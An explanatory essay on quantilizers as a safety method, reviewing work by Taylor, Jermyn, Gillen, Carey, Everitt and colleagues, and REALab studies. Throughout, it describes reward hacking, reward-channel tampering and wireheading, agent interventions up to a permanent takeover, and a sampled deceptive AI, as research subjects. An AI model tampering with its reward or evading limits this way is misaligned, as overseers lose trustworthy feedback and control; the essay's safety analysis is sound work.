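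Counting in bits is still useful. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen (2023) treats −log *q* as a measure of optimization power and suggests, as a rough intuition, that a 0.001-quantilizer of human actions is about as intelligent as a one-in-a-thousand person. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) points out that an agent that quantilizes by sampling needs about 1/*q* samples, so ten bits take about a thousand samples and twenty bits about a million. He suspects that developers would do better to train a bigger model for longer.

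Jermyn also doubts that the bits add any safety. He imagines a quantilizer that samples from a language model playing a capable biologist. At small *q*, it may draw a better biologist than any alive today, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. He concludes that quantilizing makes the model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents with no trusted distribution, not safer than the distribution itself. The reply is fair, but it doesn't remove the trade-off Jermyn describes.

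Taylor has suggested one way to loosen that trade-off, which MIRI calls targeted-impact quantilization. Designers specify a restricted domain in which the agent must have little impact, and let it act more freely elsewhere. Jermyn could not see where the improvement comes from, since the resulting algorithm looked the same to him.

### Setting *q* when *p* is unknown

Designers who have only an upper limit on *p* can divide it by the risk they will accept and use no *q* smaller than the result. This minimum is often discouragingly high. After fifty mornings without tampering, for example, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 6%. To keep the chance of an intervention under one in ten, they would then need a *q* of at least 0.6, which is not much better than imitation.

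Gillen would derive *q* from a generalization bound rather than a limit on cost, because he thinks designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. A generalization bound is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases like those it was trained on. Developers can get one by testing their model of human values on examples held out of its training. The agent would then optimize harder as the model proved more reliable. The best policy is always a quantilizer if the bound limits the average distance between proxy and true value, but under the bound Gillen uses, the best policy sometimes also drops the very top of the ranking, where the estimates of value are noisiest.

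This usefully ties *q* to something developers can measure, although the measurements may be loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a program that classifies handwritten digits, but the program's actual error is nearer 1.8%. An agent that relied on such a bound would be about nine times as cautious as it needed to be.

Interventions are hard to test for because the cases that matter are rare. If the proxy is badly wrong about one action in a million, ten thousand test examples will probably include none of those actions. A valid bound accounts for what the test may have missed, so it would not justify a tiny *q*, but it also cannot fall much below one in several thousand. Gillen's scale of value runs from 0 to 1. If 0 represents a permanent takeover, the whole difference between a good day's gardening and a bad one may be smaller than the error the bound permits.

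Whatever value of *q* the designers choose, someone will want to lower it. A commenter on Gillen's post observed that it will always be tempting to let an agent optimize a little harder. Each step does little extra damage, and people find out only afterwards that they have crossed a threshold. The commenter saw this as a coordination problem between developers as well as a theoretical one. Gillen agrees that the limit on capability will be "tempting to bypass", and hopes that people will be slower to tamper with a calculated *q* than with one picked by hand.

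The table at the start of this section shows why a company might be tempted to tighten the quantile. Going from *q* = 0.01 to *q* = 0.001 raises reward by 0.7 of a standard deviation, enough for customers to notice. It also raises the chance of an intervention from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, an increase that would go undetected for some time. Diminishing returns and the extra sampling required are reasons against tightening, but they may not persuade a company whose rival has just done it.

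Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve the quantilizing procedure when it improves itself or builds another agent. A carefully chosen *q* could therefore stop applying once the agent creates its first successor.

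## When does quantilizing beat imitating or maximizing?

Quantilizing offers the best guarantee when the proxy reward may greatly overstate an action's value but cannot understate it by much. If the proxy may also understate it by a large amount, imitation or maximization offers a better guarantee. Carey worked out these conditions in his 2019 workshop paper and tested quantilizers in three simulated games. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three but clearly beat imitation in only one.

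Taylor's proof treats every hidden effect as harmful, but a proxy can also miss good effects. If the robot gardener mends a leaking pipe, it may keep a neighbour's cellar dry, and the camera would not record that.

### The robust reward problem

Carey divides the true reward of an action into two parts:

true reward = *U*(*a*) + *I*(*a*).

Here *U*(*a*) is the proxy reward, which he calls explicit, and *I*(*a*) is an implicit reward that the agent never observes. *I*(*a*) is negative for a hidden cost and positive for a hidden benefit.

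A robust reward problem consists of a set of actions, a proxy reward for each, a distribution *D* of human demonstrations, and a set of implicit reward functions that the designers consider possible. The agent commits to a strategy, and an imagined opponent then picks the implicit reward function that is worst for that strategy. The strategy's guarantee is its expected true reward in this worst case.

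If the opponent could pick any function, no strategy would have a guarantee. Carey therefore requires the average implicit reward under *D* to be at least −*k*. The reasoning is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will show it in the demonstrations. In the garden, *k* is 0.014.

Some sets of demonstrations fail this requirement. Readers of Carey's post *When to use quantilization* discussed schools that judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. A school might hire at random from the teachers with the best scores, some of whom have drilled their pupils for the test. One participant observed that hiring this way works if the teachers' scores contain a fixed, finite amount of counterfeit performance. If all the teachers exploit the tests as far as they can, nothing keeps *k* small.

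### When hidden benefits have a ceiling

Suppose the designers know that no action has an implicit reward above some number *c*, although losses may be of any size. Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to this case. A *q*-quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus

(*k* + (1 − *q*) *c*) / *q*.

When *c* = 0, this is the earlier guarantee. Carey also proves that a quantilizer always has the best guarantee, though it may be the one with *q* = 1, which is an imitator.

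If the ceiling on the hidden benefit of any action in the garden were 0.1, the gardeners' average of −0.014 could conceal a much larger harm, because the unseen benefits of everyday jobs such as mowing might almost cancel it. A quantilizer that dropped those jobs would lose their benefits and keep the harm.

Rearranging the formula shows that the best *q* is the one designers would choose if the expected hidden cost were *k* + *c*, which here is 0.114 instead of 0.014. The best *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.65, where the guarantee is 0.64, only slightly more than the imitator's 0.61. If *q* stayed at 0.2, the guarantee would fall from 0.77 to 0.37. Once *c* exceeds about 0.21, imitation is best.

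### When only losses have a limit

Now suppose there is a limit to the hidden harm any action can do, but no limit to the hidden benefit. A robot that chooses which flowers to sow might be in this position, because a bad choice wastes a packet of seed, while a good one might please visitors in ways no camera measures.

Say that the best variety has a proxy reward of 0.90, the top tenth of the gardeners' choices average 0.85, and all their choices average 0.60. Let *k* be 0.05. The guarantees then depend on the worst possible hidden loss:

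| Worst hidden loss | Imitator | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The quantilizer never has the best guarantee. The opponent can assign the worst loss to every variety the quantilizer keeps and offset this in the average with large benefits on the varieties it drops, so the demonstrations don't protect the quantilizer. It may then suffer the same loss as the maximizer, which gets the highest proxy reward. Carey proves that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of pure imitation and pure maximization.

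### When neither has a limit

If hidden costs and benefits can both be of any size, only exact imitation of *D* has a guarantee. The gardeners pull weeds on 15% of mornings and mow on 15%. Suppose a robot copies them, except that it weeds on 16% and mows on 14%. The opponent can give weeding a hidden cost of 1,000 and mowing a hidden benefit of 1,000. These cancel for the gardeners but leave the robot with an average net cost of 20 a morning, which the opponent can make as large as they like by scaling up both values.

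Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, escape this result by adding an assumption. They require the proxy reward and the true reward to have a positive correlation *r* under the base policy, but allow errors of either sign. Applied to a single choice by a *q*-quantilizer that keeps only whole actions, their theorem becomes

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²)(1/*q* − 1))) / *r*.

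Both gains are improvements over the base distribution, measured in standard deviations. If proxy rewards follow a bell curve, the right side is positive when the correlation *r* exceeds about 0.60 at *q* = 0.5, 0.81 at *q* = 0.1, and 0.96 at *q* = 0.01.

The theorem is useful for proxies with many moderate errors, but catastrophic interventions ruin the correlation it relies on. Suppose one draw in a million is a takeover that lowers true reward by a billion times its usual spread. Because takeovers combine a high proxy reward with a terrible true reward, the correlation over the whole base distribution is slightly negative, and the theorem no longer applies. Designers who estimated *r* from a sample of ordinary actions would probably miss this.

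### Which case describes interventions?

A successful intervention has negative implicit reward because the proxy overstates its value, so interventions by themselves fit the case where quantilizing does best. Even a permanent takeover arguably does only finite harm, which would limit losses. But if that limit is something like a billion, a maximizer is guaranteed only the highest proxy reward minus a billion, and imitation is far better.

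The limit on hidden benefits is hard to satisfy because it must hold for honest actions too. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey considers a limit on losses unrealistic, because the actions of people or AI systems can bring astronomical benefits or harms. For a fully general, autonomous agent, he thinks the appropriate model has no limit on either, and only imitation is safe in theory.

Carey is more hopeful about some narrower tasks, under four conditions. Doing somewhat better than a person must be enough. People must express everything important in either the reward or the demonstrations. The agent must not make enormous, unnoticed benefits any rarer than they are when people do the work. Proxy rewards must vary enough to make departing from imitation worthwhile. He leaves open whether any important real task meets all four.

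The condition about unnoticed benefits addresses a problem that Taylor calls butterfly effects. A gardener who stops to chat may delay a stranger by a minute, and the delay may eventually change something very important. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of good in this way and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. For the gardeners, the good and harm roughly cancel. Taylor's bound counts only the harm, which averages 500 under *D*, so the limit on expected harm for a 0.1-quantilizer is 5,000. That limit is useless to someone deciding whether to run a robot gardener. This is why, as MIRI reports, quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions have extreme expected values.

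The harm may not occur if the ranking is unrelated to distant effects, because the top tenth of actions should then have about the same mixture of good and bad distant effects as the rest, and these will still roughly cancel. The danger is greater if the agent can predict distant effects and its proxy reward depends on them. It might then favour ordinary-looking actions that help the garden years later by drying out a nearby town's reservoir. People take such actions too, but they don't select them for those effects.

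The limit on the chance of an intervention, *p* / *q*, still holds in all three of Carey's cases, because it covers only interventions and doesn't depend on hidden benefits. But designers lose any assurance about the agent's overall effect, including the effect of its honest work, so an agent that very rarely intervenes could still be worse than an imitator.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raised a different worry, that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit. The guarantee only requires the average cost under *D* to be finite, so a single action can have a cost of a billion if people take it rarely enough. The worry still matters in practice, because without some limit on individual costs, designers can't learn much about the average from a sample, since one unseen action could outweigh everything they have observed.

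### Three games with altered rewards

Carey tested quantilizers in altered versions of three standard environments. In each, the agent received a proxy reward while Carey tracked a different true reward. A trajectory is the record of one complete play.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Human trajectories | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley to a finish line on the right | Distance to the right at each time step | Minus 1 for each time step | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
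| Hopper: make a one-legged robot hop forward | Average forward lean of the ankle | Time upright plus distance travelled | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

Carey played Mountain Car himself. He and a student volunteer played Hopper for about four hours in total. Their separate counts add up to 3,735 trajectories, 100 fewer than the total he reports. The pinball games came from a public collection of human Atari play.

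The imitators were neural networks that learned to predict the players' moves. To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the trajectories by proxy reward and trained the same kind of network on only the top fraction *q*. He describes *q* as ranging from 0.125 to 0.5, but reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs using different random seeds. The maximizers used standard reinforcement learning algorithms: SARSA for Mountain Car, PPO for Hopper and Rainbow for pinball.

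All three maximizers earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and the quantilizers always earned more true reward than they did. This is weak evidence for quantilizing, because Carey gave the agents proxies that a maximizer could game. He included pinball because players already knew about the bumper trick. Imitators were harder to beat. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger *q* hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators. Carey therefore overstates his results when he writes in the abstract that quantilizing "outperforms baselines on these tasks".

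The pattern also conflicts with the theory. Only pinball met the condition for Taylor's guarantee, because the bumper penalty can lower the true reward but never raise it. Carey treats the implicit reward in the other two games as having no limit in either direction, so quantilizers had no guarantee there.

### Why did only Hopper favour quantilizing?

A guarantee only sets a lower bound on performance, so an agent may do well without one. Among the human players of Hopper, those who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the top 1% of trajectories by lean had higher true reward than average. Lean was a good proxy within the range of human play, but the maximizer ended up outside that range, where lean was a terrible proxy.

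In pinball, the quantilizers' scores showed no clear trend as *q* fell, so selection added little or no proxy reward. This suggests a problem with the learning more than with Taylor's theorem.

Lack of data is one likely cause. At *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer learned from about 38 trajectories in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in pinball. *Decision Transformer* (2021) reports a cleaner test of the same procedure, because it ranked the data by true reward before cloning, which means training a network to copy recorded behaviour. With plentiful data from a Hopper agent that was still learning, cloning the best 10% scored 70.6, against 27.6 for cloning everything. On four Atari games with little data, cloning the best 10% was worse every time, scoring 28.5 against 138.9 in Breakout and 2.5 against 85.2 in Pong. Carey's results in Hopper and pinball fit this pattern.

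Discarding data also helps less when most of it is already good. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) compared cloning all trajectories with cloning only the best half on a robot arm. On the hardest task, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the best half scored 0.72 and the full set scored 0.82. Selection brought no visible benefit, though results varied enough between runs that the gap may be due to chance.

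Carey's agents also differ from the quantilizer in the theorems in two ways. First, he ranked trajectories by the reward they obtained, whereas a true quantilizer ranks them by expected reward. Some of the best pinball games may have scored well because of lucky bounces, which copying the player's moves wouldn't reproduce. Second, in Hopper, the agents made the average of the joint movements their networks predicted, weighted by probability, instead of sampling one. If half the players would bend a joint one way and half the other, the agent would hold it still, which none of the players would do. The cap on probability ratios does not cover such an agent, even though quantilizing did best in Hopper.

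Designers can avoid the shortage of data by training an imitator on everything and selecting among its suggestions afterwards. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) notes that low-scoring trajectories can still teach a model how its environment works, and that cloning only the top fraction loses this information. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a similar kind of selection on robot-control models. It drew 75 candidate actions at a time from a trained model and favoured those with higher predicted scores for safety and task success, without always taking the top one. The unsteered model completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and moderate selection added 8 to 9 percentage points. Very weak selection lost most of this gain. The method isn't quantilizing, because it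 gives higher-scoring candidates smoothly increasing weight instead of applying a cut-off. But it shows moderate selection beating imitation in a much more capable system than Carey's.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways true reward can respond as selection grows stronger. It can rise throughout, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A middle value of *q* is best only when true reward rises and then falls, so no single experiment could show that a middle value is generally best. Carey's Hopper results look like a rise and then a fall, while his other two games look more like a fall from the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, however little designers can tell the agent about the true reward, there is some proxy for which suitably limited optimization beats acting without that information.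 The proof doesn't show designers how to find that proxy or how to recognize the right limit before passing it.

Carey's experiments tested misspecified rewards in small, old systems. Two of the three games used networks with two layers of twenty units. No agent could tamper with its reward channel, because the game program calculated the reward and no move could alter that program. The bumper trick and the forward lean each exploited a badly chosen reward rule, as the circling boat in CoastRunners did.

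One of Laidlaw and colleagues' five environments comes closer to an agent intervening in its own reward. A robot has to water tomatoes in a simple grid, but it can instead stand in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The base policy earned a true reward of 5.9, and an agent that maximized the proxy earned 2.4. The best agent penalized for departing from the base policy's usual states and actions earned 9.2. Like a quantilizer, that agent relied on a trusted policy, but it still maximized its penalized reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a quantilizer on this task.

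## Does quantilizing help when the reward signal can be corrupted?

Quantilizing helps against corrupted rewards when honest ways of scoring highly greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg proved a version of this in their 2017 paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, and tested a quantilizing agent on a small grid. Of the published work on quantilizers, their paper deals most directly with agents whose reward signal can be false. But many real interventions by agents in their own reward would break the proof's assumptions, and the quantilizing agent did badly in one of the paper's test layouts.

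### States where the reward is wrong

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process. The agent's action affects which state the environment enters next, and each state has a reward, here between 0 and 1. A corrupt reward Markov decision process adds a corruption function, which converts each state's true reward into the reward the agent observes. A state is corrupt if these two rewards differ.

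The paper's running example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 whatever the true reward. The same model covers the boat that circles in CoastRunners, where the loop is a corrupt state, and an agent that hijacks its reward channel. A scoring bug and a takeover are equivalent in this model because the observed reward is wrong in both cases.

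Corruption is harder to handle than random noise. A noisy sensor is right on average, so an agent can learn the true reward by visiting a state many times. But if a robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads 1 on every visit, repeated visits don't reveal the true reward.

The measure of success is regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knows which environment it is in. Averaged over time, regret lies between 0 and 1. Worst-case regret is an agent's highest regret across the environments the designers consider possible.

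### Why some assumption is unavoidable

If the designers don't rule out any true reward function or corruption function, no agent can guarantee good performance. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem shows that any agent's worst-case regret is then at least half of the largest regret any agent could have.

The proof pairs each environment with a twin. A state with true reward *r* in the original has true reward 1 − *r* in the twin, and a different corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore can't distinguish the two environments and behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of *G* over *t* steps in the original, it earns *t* − *G* in the twin.

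Let *B* be the best possible total in the original and *W* the worst. The best possible total in the twin is then *t* − *W*. The agent's regret is *B* − *G* in the original and (*t* − *W*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *W* in the twin. The two regrets add up to *B* − *W*, so the larger is at least half of *B* − *W*. Applying this to the environment with the widest gap between best and worst totals gives the theorem.

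The house robot cannot tell from its rewards alone whether the shower's reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round. This is a more general form of the robot gardener's difficulty in telling whether the box or the camera was what counted. Designers therefore have to supply some information about how corruption works.

One of the two assumptions Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues make is that at most *m* of the *n* states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, but that fails for the robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and for the boat that circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

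The other is that the environment is easy, in three respects. The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. It can stay in any state for any length of time. And high rewards are common, in that for every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. So at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth have one of 0.9 or more.

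### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

An agent can still have high regret if it treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. Such an agent uses its beliefs about which states are likely to be corrupt to estimate the true reward, then maximizes that estimate. It has no incentive to stand in the shower if it thinks the shower's reward is false. But even under both assumptions, its long-run regret can be as high as 1 − 1/*n*, no better than that of an agent that maximizes observed reward.

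Suppose an agent can visit ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After visiting them all, it decides that the state with an observed reward of 1.0 is probably the best, so it goes there and stays. But its observations also fit a world in which that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0. In that world, only two states are corrupt, and the agent's regret is 0.9.

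Making the agent more suspicious doesn't help. An agent that distrusts perfect scores might settle on the state with an observed reward of 0.9, but in another permitted world that state's reward is the corrupted one. As long as the agent's beliefs lead it to commit to a single state, an opponent who knows those beliefs can corrupt that state's reward.

This result concerns the worst case and is less damning than it looks. By definition, no agent does better than this one on average over the possible worlds, weighted by this agent's beliefs about how likely each is. Designers who could give the agent accurate beliefs about corruption would have little reason to quantilize. The theorem matters more when they can't, as with interventions that nobody has thought of yet.

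### The quantilizing agent and its bound

The agent in the paper follows a short procedure:

1. It wanders at random until it has visited every state, and notes the observed reward of each.
2. It lists the states with an observed reward of at least δ.
3. It picks one of these at random, with equal probability, goes there and stays for good.

In Taylor's terms, the base distribution gives every state the same probability, so the intervention probability *p* is *m*/*n*. If *N* states reach the threshold, the quantile fraction *q* is *N*/*n*. At most *m* of those *N* states are corrupt, so the chance of settling in a corrupt one is at most *m*/*N*, which equals *p*/*q*.

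Here, however, the designers set a reward threshold rather than a share of probability. In the garden, a high enough threshold would leave only the card. The assumption that high rewards are common prevents this, because it means that at least (1 − δ)*n* states are worth δ or more.

The regret bound follows in three steps. In the worst case, every corrupt state on the list has a true reward of 0 and every honest one has a true reward of exactly δ. The agent's average true reward is then at least

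δ (1 − *m*/*N*).

Replacing *N* with its minimum, (1 − δ)*n*, gives

δ (1 − *m* / ((1 − δ)*n*)).

Corruption could also shorten the list by making a good state look bad. But a corrupt state that is good cannot also be a bad state that looks good, so the guarantee still holds.

Raising δ improves the honest states on the list but leaves fewer of them. The two effects balance when 1 − δ = √(*m*/*n*), and the guaranteed reward is then (1 − √(*m*/*n*))². Since the informed agent earns at most 1, regret is at most

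1 − (1 − √(*m*/*n*))².

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold δ | Highest chance of settling in a corrupt state | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 |

With 0.1% of states corrupt, the regret bound is about 0.06, whereas the evidence-weighing agent could have regret close to 1. An agent that settled in a state chosen completely at random would be guaranteed an average reward of only about 0.5.

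Acting at random protects an agent because corrupt states tend to be exactly the states that a maximizer prefers. It would not help if corrupt states were scattered by chance. The paper compares the agent to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists and very slow on a few. Shuffling the list first protects against someone who supplies a slow list on purpose, much as acting at random protects the agent from corrupt states.

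This result gives limited assurance about interventions, partly because some could do far more harm than others. An agent that follows the top row of the table may have a 3.2% chance of settling in a corrupt state, about 32 times the chance of picking one at random. That risk is worth taking if the worst outcome is a robot that stands in the shower all day, but not if it is a permanent takeover.

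The agent also explores every state, including every corrupt one, before it settles in any of them. If the operators are locked out in one of those states, the agent locks them out at least once. The bound does not count this because it assumes the agent can always leave a state and uses a long-run average, which gives no weight to a brief early phase. A quantilizer that ranks actions by predicted reward would not need to try each intervention to learn its reward.

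### Why ordinary randomness is not enough

Reinforcement learning algorithms already use randomness to explore. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random action. A softmax agent can take any action, but is more likely to take those with higher estimated values. The paper uses a small example to show that neither method gives protection comparable to quantilizing.

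Suppose an agent can reach two states. The honest state has a reward just below 1, while the corrupt state has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One of the agent's 100 actions leads to the honest state, and the other 99 lead to the corrupt state. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 prefers the actions that lead to the corrupt state, and its random actions nearly always lead there too, so it reaches the honest state on about one step in a thousand. A softmax agent reaches it on fewer than one step in a hundred. The quantilizing agent lists both states and picks between them with equal probability, so its average true reward is about 0.5.

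The quantilizing agent does better here because it counts states, not actions, so its protection depends on how the designers divide the world into states. If they distinguished 99 places to stand in the shower, each with the same false reward, the agent would end up in the shower 99 times in 100. A base distribution that reflects how often people do things doesn't have this weakness.

### When the agent has to keep moving

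Few real tasks let an agent earn a high reward by staying in one state. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues explain why quantilizing fails when it is extended to other tasks in the natural way, by picking at random among policies with high observed reward. There may be thousands of policies that reach the corrupt state (the shower), leave it and come back. The policies with the highest observed reward could then all get it from that state, and choosing among them at random would not avoid it.

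Their general agent therefore ensures that its candidate policies get their rewards from different states. A state's contribution to a policy is the share of time the agent spends there under that policy, multiplied by the observed reward. A set of *k* states supports a policy at level δ if each state in the set contributes at least δ/*k*. For example, suppose a robot goes round a loop of four rooms, spending equal time in each, and two rooms give a reward of 1 while the others give 0. Each room with a reward contributes 1/4, so together the two support the policy at level 0.5.

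The agent collects policies whose supporting sets of states do not overlap, choosing them so that the sets cover as many states as possible. It then picks one of these states at random and follows the policy that the state supports. Because the sets do not overlap, one corrupt state can damage only one candidate policy. Policies supported by more states are more likely to be chosen, which is sensible because it would take more corrupt states to ruin them.

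If *N* is now the number of states in all the sets together, regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − *m*/*N*). This bound no longer requires high rewards to be common or the agent to be able to stay put, but it is often weak. A robot that must walk for nine steps before each rewarding step has an average observed reward of at most 0.1. No policy then has support above level 0.1, so the bound on regret is at least 0.9. Part of that figure is an artefact of comparing the robot with an agent that earns 1 at every step, which may be impossible.

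Computation is a bigger obstacle, because the agent has to estimate the value of every policy before it chooses one. On a grid of 25 tiles with five actions on each, there are about 300 million billion policies, even without counting those that act at random. The paper offers the definition for theoretical purposes only and leaves a practical approximation to others.

### What happened on the grid

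The experiments compared the simpler quantilizing agent with two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action. One version explored with ε = 0.1 and the other with softmax. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps on the grid mentioned earlier, where goal tiles are worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile shows 1 but is worth 0. The grid had 25 tiles, of which one, two or four were goals, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1.

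The table gives the average true rewards. The last two rows are calculated from the layout of the grid, and show the average rewards for an agent that followed the definition exactly and for one that settled on a random tile.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
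| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Quantilizing as defined (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Random tile (calculated) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The quantilizing agent always beat both forms of Q-learning, which spent most of their time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, it averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. Individual runs varied widely, because in each run the agent settles on one tile and earns either 0.9 or nothing from then on. An agent that follows the definition picks the corrupt tile in about one run in five and never leaves it.

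The results with one goal tile are puzzling. Only the goal tile and the corrupt tile exceed the threshold, whether δ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so the list should contain the same two tiles and the agent should earn about 0.45 each time. Instead, its true reward fell from 0.378 to 0.049 as δ rose, and at δ = 0.8 it did worse than an agent that settled on a random tile. Chance can't explain a gap that large over 100 runs. The program must have departed from the definition somewhere, and the paper doesn't say how.

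The experiments also don't test the main bound. For one corrupt tile in 25, the recommended value of δ is 0.8, which guarantees a true reward of 0.64 only if at least half the tiles are worth 0.5 or more, and at most four of the 25 were. The cruder guarantee δ(1 − *m*/*N*) doesn't require that assumption and gives 0.4 with one goal tile, but the measured reward was 0.049.

The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reports only the layout with four goal tiles, where the thresholds gave similar results. It warns that the loss of performance may be much larger when corrupt states are numerous or high-reward states are scarce. But it omits the results for the grid with one goal tile, where high-reward states are scarce and the agent did badly.

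### Are interventions rare enough?

The paper also speculates about its opening examples. The boat that circled in CoastRunners scored only about 20% more than a boat that won the race, so a quantilizing agent could give up about 20% of the observed reward and choose from a large range of winning policies. The researchers expect that an agent able to hijack its reward channel, which they call wireheading, would have to give up more. They suggest that wireheading policies may be comparatively rare, because overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions.

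*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a bug in some versions of Super Mario that supports this suggestion. Certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. Someone pressing buttons at random would almost never hit on such a sequence.

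But doing the task honestly also takes a particular sequence of actions. Suppose an agent picks at random from ten actions at each step. A hijack that needs six particular actions in a row will come up once in a million attempts on average, and an honest job that needs eight will come up once in a hundred million, so the hijack is a hundred times as likely. The length of a hijack therefore protects a quantilizer only if the hijack takes more precise steps than the task does.

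Interventions may also require very little precision. In *REALab* (2020), a simulated three-dimensional world built to study tampering, an agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor. Anything that moves the blocks changes the feedback, and an agent can push one without touching it directly. *REALab* describes the range of possible interventions as small compared with that in the real world, where the sources of feedback are also more closely tied to the task.

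In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in this world. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. An agent trained on the true rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. It earned 14.8 and still tampered in 6% of episodes.

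That 6% is a rough guide to how often competent, honest behaviour disturbs badly placed equipment. If designers used the honest agent as the base distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer could tamper in at most 60% of episodes. The actual figure might be much lower, because some of those accidents probably reduced the observed feedback or barely raised it, so they would not rank near the top. Even so, the intervention probability was far above one in a million.

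Uesato and colleagues also mention that tampering put the standard agent's returns on a scale roughly 300 times that of the untampered task. If a designer rescaled rewards so that successful tampering scored 1, the best honest policy would score about 0.003. The threshold δ would have to be lower still to let any honest policy onto the list, and a guarantee of at most δ would then be almost useless. Taylor's quantilizer avoids this particular problem because it keeps a share of probability, however large the top rewards are. A cap on observed reward would also help if the agent could not tamper with the cap.

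### Corruption that the agent can change

The 2017 results assume a finite number of states, no traps, and corruption that is always the same in the same state. The last assumption fits interventions poorly, since a successful one changes the reward the agent observes everywhere else. A gardener that puts a card in front of the camera sees a reward of 1 whether it then mows the lawn or sleeps. The paper lists corruption that the agent can influence among its open questions, along with infinitely many states and states the agent cannot observe.

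Everitt, Hutter and colleagues later treated the program that computes the reward as a part of the environment that the agent may change. Fixed corruption can still describe this if the state includes the program's condition, but the number of corrupt states then rises steeply. For example, a garden with 25 positions and a card that is either up or down has 50 states. If the card falsifies every reward when it is up, 25 of those states are corrupt. Allowing for a single lasting intervention thus makes half the states corrupt, and the bound on regret is then 0.91, which is little better than no bound. The assumption that few states are corrupt therefore suits a faulty sensor in one room much better than it suits an agent that takes over the sensor.

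Much of the later progress came from giving agents better feedback, which the 2017 paper had already proved can work better than quantilizing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it gets no evidence that the reward it observes in the shower is false. Feedback is decoupled when the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If each state's reward can be observed from more than 2*m* states, and at most *m* of them are corrupt, a majority vote always gives the true reward. One observation from a state known to be safe is also enough. The evidence-weighing agent's long-run regret then falls to zero, which no quantilizing agent can guarantee while a corrupt state remains on its list.

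Careful human evaluations given in a secure laboratory could meet this condition, and so could stories, which can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. Watching a person's actions would often fail to meet it, because those actions mainly reveal the value of nearby states. The paper recommends quantilizing when designers cannot get data that meets the condition.

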